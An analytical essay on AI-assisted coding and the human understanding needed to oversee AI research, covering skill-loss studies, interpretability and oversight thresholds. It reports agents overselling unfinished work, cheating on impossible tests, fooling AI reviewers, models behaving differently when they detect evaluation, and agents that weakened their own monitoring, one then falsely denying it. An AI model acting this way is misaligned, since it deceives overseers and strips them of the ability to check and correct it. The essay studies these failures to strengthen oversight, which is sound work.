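Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less about code when AI helps them write it. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at the same time. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run, and then a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

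Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. People with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap between the groups was largest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and diagnose errors, and smallest on questions about what a piece of code does. Questions about Trio's concepts fell in between. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they suggest a plausible reason for the pattern, which is that both groups read similar code during the tasks, while the people without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone. If that is right, people who use AI get less practice at debugging, the skill a supervisor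 needs when an agent's code fails.

Some people learned well with AI. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted nearly all the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to check their own understanding | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
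| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the people who worked without AI. But they chose how to work, so perhaps people who like to understand things both ask more questions and do better on quizzes. The two people in the top row worked almost exactly like those who had the assistant write everything, except that they asked follow-up questions afterwards. That habit is easy to copy, though two people are hardly any evidence that it works.

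Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but over half had been coding for at least seven years. Participants who worked without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so long experience with other code did not remove the difference when people had to learn something new.

An expert who supervises agents on a system they built already has what Naur called a theory of the program, and may need only a short description to see how a change fits in. But they could also slowly lose that theory over a year of approving changes they haven't read. Shen and Tamkin's trial can't show which is more common, because it lasted about an hour and ended with a quiz. It also used a chat assistant rather than agents. Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less with agents because they'd spend less time working out what to ask, but the trial didn't test this.

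*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a longer period, using the records of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. It distinguishes programmers who use AI in place of practice from those who use it alongside practice. The two groups may produce the same work with AI but differ in skill. The records are consistent with the idea that international contests, which ban AI and watch entrants in person, select for people who kept practising. Contest problems are short and the study is observational, but it still gives laboratories a reason not to judge how well a researcher could check an agent's code by what the researcher produces with the agent's help.

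### Must anyone read the code?

There is a good case for Cherny's approach. People have never read all the code they rely on, and even a Common Criteria evaluator at level 4 reads only samples. Correcting a mistake in the code fixes one program, but adding the missing instruction to the agent's context may prevent the same mistake in every later one. Errors that get through should eventually cause a failed test or a strange result, and the team can then fix them. Requiring someone to read every line would also cancel much of the benefit of running four agents at once.

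The opposing view is that checking code against what people intended requires judgement. The alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguishes crisp tasks, whose solutions are easy to verify, from fuzzy ones. A programming contest problem is crisp because the organisers have a program that marks the answers. Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated Alignment is Harder than You Think*, also class writing experiment code as crisp, although they accept that tasks which look crisp contain many judgement calls about details. That concession seems to undermine the classification. A specification may require an agent to compare the accuracy of two methods without mentioning how to treat blank answers. The agent then has to choose, and no marking program exists that can check its choice against what the researcher would have wanted.

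Supervisors can't safely rely on agents' own reports instead of checking the work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete, in 34.7% of one collection of transcripts and 5.7% of another. An AI model did most of the judging, and the wide difference suggests that the rate depends heavily on who is using the agent and for what. METR, an evaluation organisation, reviewed successful runs on tasks that would take a person more than eight hours and concluded that at least 16% were illegitimate. SpecBench compares agents' scores on the tests used to validate their work with their scores on tests kept back. In the worst tenth of cases, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points or more for every tenfold increase in the length of the program. Most of the failures came from neglected edge cases or features that interfered with each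 other, and few were deliberate tricks. Letting the agents make more attempts generally didn't help.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that in most fields later work exposes errors that earlier work missed. But they think alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, lacks safe ways to find such errors. If a mistaken experiment makes a system look safer than it is, a company may deploy the system before anyone discovers the mistake.

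### A scoring bug that passes every test

Suppose researchers want to know how much a strong model can learn from a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI that is more capable than they are. A common measure is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

recovered share = (*A* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*)

Here *W* is the weak model's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from correct answers, and *A* is the strong model's accuracy when it learns from the weak model's answers. Suppose *W* is 60% and *S* is 90% on a test of 1,000 questions.

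An agent writes the code and compares two training techniques. With technique P, the strong model gets 720 questions right and 280 wrong. Its accuracy is 72%, so it has recovered 12/30, or 40%, of the gap. With technique Q, it gets 660 right and 140 wrong, and gives 200 answers in a form that the scoring program can't read. The researchers would want to count those as wrong, which makes the accuracy 66% and the recovered share 20%. But the agent's program leaves out unreadable answers when it calculates accuracy. It reports 660/800, or 82.5%, and a recovered share of 75%, which makes Q look almost twice as good as P even though it is worse.

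The agent has also written tests, which check that all 1,000 answers reach the scoring program, that a set of correct answers scores 100%, and that a set of wrong answers scores 0%. Every test passes because none includes an unreadable answer.

Iteration makes the problem worse if the agent keeps adjusting its techniques to raise the reported share, because the agent will favour any change that makes the model's answers unreadable on questions the model would have got wrong. The loop can remove errors that lower the reported share or make a test fail, but this error does neither. Researchers tend to investigate disappointing results more closely than welcome ones, so they may never look into Q's success. They may also drop P without investigating it.

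Someone who knows only what the scoring program does in the tested cases has no reason to be suspicious. Tracing how the program works would reveal that it drops unreadable answers before the division. That could be correct in a study of how accurate a model is when it gives a usable answer. To recognise it as a bug here, a person also has to know the reason for the measure's design, which is that the three accuracies are comparable only if they cover the same questions. Catching the bug therefore takes knowledge of both the mechanism and the design rationale, though only for a few lines of code. It doesn't require understanding how the trained model arrives at its answers.

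A researcher could also catch the bug without opening the code, by asking how many answers were right and how many were wrong. For technique Q, the two counts add up to 800 instead of 1,000. As with the balance of water at Three Mile Island, a total that doesn't add up reveals a loss nobody was looking for. But the researcher has to know enough about the measure to think of asking.

### Where automated checks can replace reading

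The best counterargument is that people can improve the checks, and nobody has to read code that a good enough check covers.

Such checks already exist in mathematics. Researchers can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer verifies every step. A person must check that the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind, but doesn't have to follow the argument. When OpenAI released a set of AI-written mathematical results in October 2026, it included formal versions of many of the proofs. The Rundown AI reports that the next day the company revised 14 manuscripts and withdrew three others because a sign error had undermined an argument and work that depended on it. A proof checker will reject an argument with such an error if the argument is in the formal version.

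Code that is supposed to reproduce a known result, like AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication, is also fairly easy to check, as is code that makes a finished model run faster without changing its answers. Agents' estimated success rate on code for running models was nevertheless low, at 25%, so tasks that are easy to check can still be hard to do.

Most AI research is experimental, and nobody can state in advance everything that a correct experiment must satisfy, but checks can cover part of it. The coding tool Kiro, for example, can turn a specification into tests that try many generated inputs against a general rule. One useful rule for the scoring program would be that replacing a wrong answer with an unreadable one must not raise the score. The agent's program breaks this rule, and such tests would soon find an example. A person or another AI system would have to think of the rule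 first, but mishandled blanks are a familiar enough mistake that a good automated reviewer might well look for them.

An automated reviewer provides less assurance if it shares the agent's blind spots or if the agent can influence it. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has described agents whose write-ups fooled the AI systems reviewing them. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. The agent's own documentation helps a human reviewer navigate the code, but it isn't independent evidence that the code is correct.

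Newer models cheat less on a given test. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of its attempts at an impossible problem, compared with 45% for earlier models. But researchers also give newer models longer and harder tasks, where cheating is more common, so the overall rate may not fall.

The people who want someone to read experimental code have the better argument for now, at least for the parts that decide the result. A program may have thousands of lines for loading data and drawing charts, where many faults are obvious, and only a few dozen that calculate the score, which an expert can read in minutes. But readers can misunderstand even short programs. Pennington's professionals gave wrong answers to a third of her questions about the goals of 15-line programs. None of the figures on overselling and cheating measure how often a human reader would have caught a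 failure that an automated reviewer missed. A laboratory could find out by planting bugs like the one in the scoring program and giving the same code to human and automated reviewers.

### Cognitive debt

Programmers call shortcuts that make code harder to change later "technical debt". Storey uses "cognitive debt" for the understanding of a system that a team loses, or never acquires, as the code changes faster than the team's members learn about it. This can happen even when the code is clean and works perfectly. It may cause no trouble for some time, until the team has to explain a failure or make a change that the agents can't manage alone. Storey advises teams to record their design decisions.

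The idea is plausible, but much of the support for it is anecdotal. Storey's student team couldn't explain its own design by the eighth week, but there was no similar team working without AI to compare it with. Complaints about "AI slop" are about the quality of agents' work, not how well supervisors understand it. The figures on agents' running time and output show only that supervisors have more to keep up with.

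Shen and Tamkin's trial is better evidence because it randomly assigned who had AI. It shows that people who use AI can finish a task with less understanding of the code, which is how cognitive debt would begin. It doesn't show that the deficit grows over months, affects what a whole team knows, or causes problems later. Yao's records cover years, but they concern individuals' general skill, and an excellent programmer can know nothing about a particular system.

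Code that nobody has read isn't always a problem. If an agent writes a script to draw one chart and the researcher then deletes the script, nobody will ever need to understand it. Leaving it unread becomes a problem if other people start to build on it.

A laboratory could measure cognitive debt by questioning researchers every few months about the systems they supervise, and comparing their answers on parts that agents wrote with their answers on parts that people wrote. The comparison would have to allow for differences in difficulty, since researchers choose what to delegate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents' actions and how they divide up their computing power. These measures do not include how well staff can explain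 the code they have approved.

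## How much understanding oversight of AI-designed AI needs

Even staff who could explain every line of code they had approved could not predict in detail how the resulting model would behave. Understanding the recipe (the code, data and training method, which an AI system may have written or chosen) is different from understanding the trained model, which consists of billions of numbers that nobody set by hand.

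*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, compares training an AI model to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, but can't predict the plant's exact shape. Developers similarly choose the network's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the model's internal mechanisms emerge from these.

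Knowing how a model was trained can reveal little about what the training did to it. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company tries not to grade it, because enough grading would probably make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model. Even after staff knew about the mistake, they had to study the models to learn its effects. They found no clear harm but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

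A trained network is hard to understand no matter who wrote its training recipe. If an AI system wrote the recipe, people may not know why it was written that way either.

### A change to the data filter

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory uses a filter to choose which web pages its next model will learn from. The filter gives each page a quality score between 0 and 1 and keeps the 4 million out of 10 million pages that score at least 0.5. An AI agent proposes lowering the minimum to 0.3 for technical pages, which would add 600,000 of them. Small test models trained on the larger set write better code.

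The change to the filter is a few lines long, and a reviewer who reads it can tell exactly which pages it lets in. Some are forum threads about AI systems that deceive their operators. The old filter kept 4,000 pages on this subject, or 0.1% of the total, and the new one keeps 13,800 out of 4.6 million, or 0.3%.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to worry about this. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly, and found that discussion of AI contributes to misalignment. A reviewer who knows this can guess the direction of the effect but not its size, because the study used synthetic documents and much smaller models than a leading laboratory would train. To measure the size, the laboratory would have to train models with and without the threads and compare them.

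Suppose the filter once had a separate rule against such threads, and an engineer deleted it two years ago because nearly all of them scored below 0.5 anyway. Since then, the 0.5 limit has also served in place of that rule, but nothing in the code shows this. Only someone who knows the history would see that the agent's change defeats this second purpose. Harter's winter override similarly looked unnecessary in July.

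### What each task requires

Oversight includes several tasks, and they need different knowledge. The table applies them to the model that the laboratory trains with the new filter.

| Task | Understanding it needs | What a reviewer without it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a release | What the model does in the conditions of use; why the old filter had its limit | The tests measured coding, but the change also affected what the model read about AI |
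| Noticing a fault | What the model should do, and what it is doing now | The model more often reports unfinished work as complete, though each report looks plausible |
| Stopping or replacing the model | What depends on the model, and what its replacement does | The laboratory trained the backup model with the same filter |
| Changing the model | How the filter works and why; which properties of the model will survive more training | Restoring the old limit affects only the next model, not the one already in use |
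| Answering for the model | Why people accepted the change, and on what evidence | The only available answer is that the agent recommended it and the tests passed |

Stopping the model takes the least knowledge, as long as someone has arranged a replacement in advance. Changing it takes the most, because it involves both the recipe and the trained model. The laboratory could restore the limit and train again, which is slow and expensive, or give the existing model further training to make it more honest. People would then need to know whether the further training had changed the model's behaviour in general or only in the situations the training covered.

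Refusing a change takes less understanding than approving it, because a reviewer can justify a refusal, but not an approval, by pointing out that nobody has tested the model's honesty. However, a laboratory that refused every change it didn't fully understand would make very few changes.

### Are behavioural tests enough?

People approve many useful things without knowing how they work. In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter cites metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it acts. Doctors rely on long experience of its effects. Perhaps overseers could rely on a model's test results in the same way, if the tests covered all the conditions in which people will use it.

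Behaviour is also easier to study in a model than in a patient. Researchers can run identical copies thousands of times, changing one detail at a time. The essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues that serious research of this kind could be very powerful, especially since AI systems can do much of the work.

Detecting rare faults takes many tests. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* on each task, the chance of no misbehaviour in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, this is about 5%, so 3,000 clean tests are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 0.1%. At a rate just below that, a model that performs ten million tasks a day could still misbehave almost 10,000 times a day.

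The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, accepts that some failures will appear only after release, however much a developer tests. Her remedy is to have reasoning models look for signs of misbehaviour in how users respond. This helps developers notice faults, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release, and it would miss faults that users don't notice.

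Unlike metformin in a clinical trial, a model may detect that it is being tested. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour 0% of the time on one test, but 8% of the time after researchers subtracted from its internal activity a pattern associated with being evaluated. The subtraction may have altered other things too, so 8% isn't necessarily the rate in real use. Still, this result, which came from looking inside the model, is a good reason to distrust the 0%.

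### Evaluations based on understanding

In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued that behavioural tests would probably be adequate for measuring what a model can do but not whether it is aligned. He thought judging alignment would likely require evidence about the model's internal mechanisms, because a model that is trying to deceive its testers will behave well whenever it expects them to be watching. A model would find it harder to hide a capability from developers who train it specifically to display that capability.

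Hubinger wanted evaluators to examine the model and also to check whether its developer understood what sort of model training had produced and why. The standard would get stricter as models became more capable. In the filter example, the laboratory would have to explain how the extra pages had affected the model, not just report its coding score. Hubinger admitted that nobody knew how to prove such understanding. He worried that one existing technique would allow the empty explanation that every part of a model is relevant to everything it does.

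The idea has not become the basis for auditing, and the AI Assurance Levels don't depend on it.

Amodei places his hopes in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers at his company had found over 30 million "features", patterns of activity that correspond to concepts, in a medium-sized model called Claude 3 Sonnet. They had also begun to trace how features combine. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce the answer, Austin. In another experiment, one team secretly gave a model a flaw and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools.

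Amodei wants to turn this into something like a brain scan that would be highly likely to find problems such as a tendency to lie. In April 2025, he was willing to bet that such a scan would exist within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so 30 million would be at most about 3% of them.

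Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind works on interpretability, used to think it was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. Finding a mechanism for deception would be good evidence that a model is deceptive, but failing to find one might only mean that researchers had missed it. He asks whether they would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they had not.

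One reader replied that people who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out the rest. This is clever in principle, but another commenter pointed out that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model they address.

Nanda doesn't think behavioural tests are highly reliable either, and recommends combining several imperfect methods. Suppose tests miss 20% of deceptive models and interpretability misses 30%. If the misses are independent, only 6% of deceptive models escape both. If the same models tend to evade both methods, up to 20% do. The benefit therefore depends on whether the methods fail for different reasons, which is hard to establish without models known to be deceptive.

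Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. A method that found 90% of problems would meet Anthropic's goal of detecting most of them, but it would fall far short of the 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe that Nanda suggests "highly reliable" could mean. Nanda has the better argument on whether interpretability alone could justify releasing a dangerous system. But the experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports Amodei's view that partial progress is valuable, because a reviewer can use incomplete knowledge of a model's internals to reject a reassuring test result.

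Nanda's team has since adopted his position. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now works on specific safety problems and measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious form of interpretability is probably dead.

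*Balancing Rigor and Utility* supports the change but asks how researchers would notice that a proxy task was no longer related to safety. For example, a laboratory might measure honesty by the rate of false progress reports in a standard exercise. If later models learned to recognise the exercise, the rate could fall without the models becoming more honest. To notice this, someone would need to know why the laboratory chose that measure and what could make it misleading.

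### Knowing what happened but not why

In October 2026, OpenAI reported on the two internal agents that had weakened safeguards, a case that showed the limits of its own understanding. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one incident dates from 3 October, and the company discovered the other on 6 October. Both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken it. One of them falsely told its user that it had not done so.

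OpenAI therefore knew what had happened and what the agents had considered. It suggested the behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents were too determined to finish their tasks. But it said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

The company could still do several oversight tasks without an explanation. It noticed the incidents, described them publicly and began making monitoring harder to disable. It was also developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

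Predicting other cases requires understanding why the agents acted as they did. If they were too persistent, they should also override other obstacles, such as spending limits, and training them to stop and ask should help. If they had learned to avoid monitoring specifically, they might respect spending limits but look for other ways to avoid being watched. The false denial fits the second explanation better, though an agent can also misreport its work by mistake. Until someone tests these explanations against each other, OpenAI can't be confident that a remedy for the two known cases will prevent the next one.

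This "why" is a question about cause, and there may be no design rationale to find. Presumably nobody at OpenAI wanted agents to weaken monitoring, so asking the designers what the behaviour was for would not help.

### Is there a minimum?

If even developers lack explanations, one might ask how little a supervisor can know before supervision becomes pointless. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "cognitive integrity threshold", the least understanding a person needs for meaningful oversight in a given role. It consists of three abilities:

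- checking an output beyond whether it looks plausible;
- reconstructing the reasoning behind it under time pressure;
- recognising when a task has gone beyond safe limits and passing it to someone else.

A person who lacks one of these can't make up for it with the others. But a person can meet the threshold without being able to do the whole job by hand. A software supervisor, for example, may forget a language's syntax but must still understand the program's assumptions and how it could fail.

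Lin and colleagues claim that oversight often collapses abruptly once understanding falls below the threshold. Their diagram shows understanding declining steadily across a horizontal line that separates "active governance" from "empty oversight". They offer the diagram as an illustration, report no data of their own, and call for empirical studies.

Their argument does explain why the loss might look sudden. While an AI system works well, it makes up for what its supervisor has forgotten, so nobody notices the decline until something unusual happens and the supervisor can't cope. But the supervisor would also fail this way if understanding and the ability to intervene had both been declining gradually for years, so discovering the loss suddenly isn't evidence that it happened suddenly.

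The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes the loss as gradual, with human competence depreciating "task by task", but it has no measurements of this decline either. The experiments on taking over from automation don't settle the question, because they varied how much the machine does, not how much the person understands. To find a threshold, researchers would have to measure how well many supervisors understand a system, give them unfamiliar faults, and see whether success drops sharply below a certain score. Success might drop sharply for some faults and not others. For example, a supervisor who doesn't know that a backup model exists can't switch to it, however much else they know.

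Institutions can still set a minimum level of understanding without a natural threshold. Driving tests have a pass mark, even though scoring one point lower doesn't suddenly make a driver dangerous. Lin and colleagues suggest that supervisors regularly diagnose deliberately planted bugs and explain a program's design without AI help. This seems sensible whatever the shape of the decline. *The oversight paradox* sets a stricter standard, requiring that the person could still do the job without the AI. That may be reasonable for a lawyer who reviews contracts, but no one has ever done a language model's job by working through the calculations with its billions of weights.

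The second ability on the list runs into a similar difficulty. A reviewer could learn to reconstruct the reasoning behind the data filter, but nobody can yet reconstruct most of what happens inside the trained model. If the minimum covers the model too, nobody meets it today, including the developers. Lin and colleagues say that an organisation that can't meet the minimum should redesign the system, narrow the supervisor's role or move responsibility to people who can meet it. For a trained model there may be no such people, which leaves restricting what the model is allowed to do. They also insist that blame should follow control, so the people who set up an impossible supervisory role should answer for it rather than the supervisor. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but a law can't ensure that the person with the power to intervene can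 tell when to do so.

In a June 2026 editorial in the journal *Science*, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warn that time to understand AI is running short. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they argue that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems, and that people's understanding of AI is shrinking while AI's understanding of people grows.

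Researchers' understanding is plausibly "shrinking" as a share of what there is to understand, because AI systems are changing faster than people can study them. It is doubtful that researchers know less than they did, since a few years ago nobody could identify millions of concepts inside a model. The other half of the warning bears directly on oversight, because an AI system that is good at predicting what will reassure a reviewer can write a reassuring explanation whether or not it is true.

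### Sharing and delegating understanding

No single person has to know everything in the table. Lin and colleagues treat understanding as partly a property of teams, held in their roles, records and routines. In the filter example, one engineer may remember the deleted rule, a safety researcher may know Tice and colleagues' results, and a release manager may know what the tests covered. Together they know enough to stop the change. But they could miss the problem if each approves only their own part, because the engineer would see what looks like a harmless adjustment to a limit, the researcher would never hear about the change, and the manager would see a better coding score.

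Someone therefore has to understand how the parts affect one another. That person needn't be an expert on any of them, but must know that a data filter can affect a model's honesty as well as its skills, and must know whom to ask about each. They also need the authority to delay the release until they get an answer.

Another AI system can read every page that the filter lets in without getting tired, which makes delegating to it more tempting. AI systems already label the features that interpretability researchers find in models. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, warns that an AI-written explanation of a model's internal activity may be invented. The explanation could say that the model is thinking about being evaluated when the activity contains nothing of the kind, and no one can trace which part of the activity produced which part of the explanation.

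People can delegate safely to a chess engine whose moves they don't understand, because the result of the game shows whether the moves were good. No comparable result shows whether a model is honest, so a person who delegates that question needs another way to check the answer.

A person can check an explanation without following all of it if they know what would prove it wrong. Suppose an AI reviewer blames a model's false progress reports on 9,800 forum threads added to its training data. The laboratory can train two small models, one with those threads and one without, and compare how often they make false reports. If there is no difference, the explanation is probably wrong, or at least doesn't hold for small models. The person must understand the experiment well enough to know that the two models should differ in nothing else, and that the result is inconclusive if the models can recognise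 the test.

The laboratory can also test the reviewer by giving it some models with planted flaws and some without. If the reviewer finds most of the planted flaws and rarely reports flaws that don't exist, people can place some trust in it, but only for similar kinds of flaws. So a person who delegates the details still has to know what they want the model to do, how the reviewer tends to fail and which decisions to keep for themselves.
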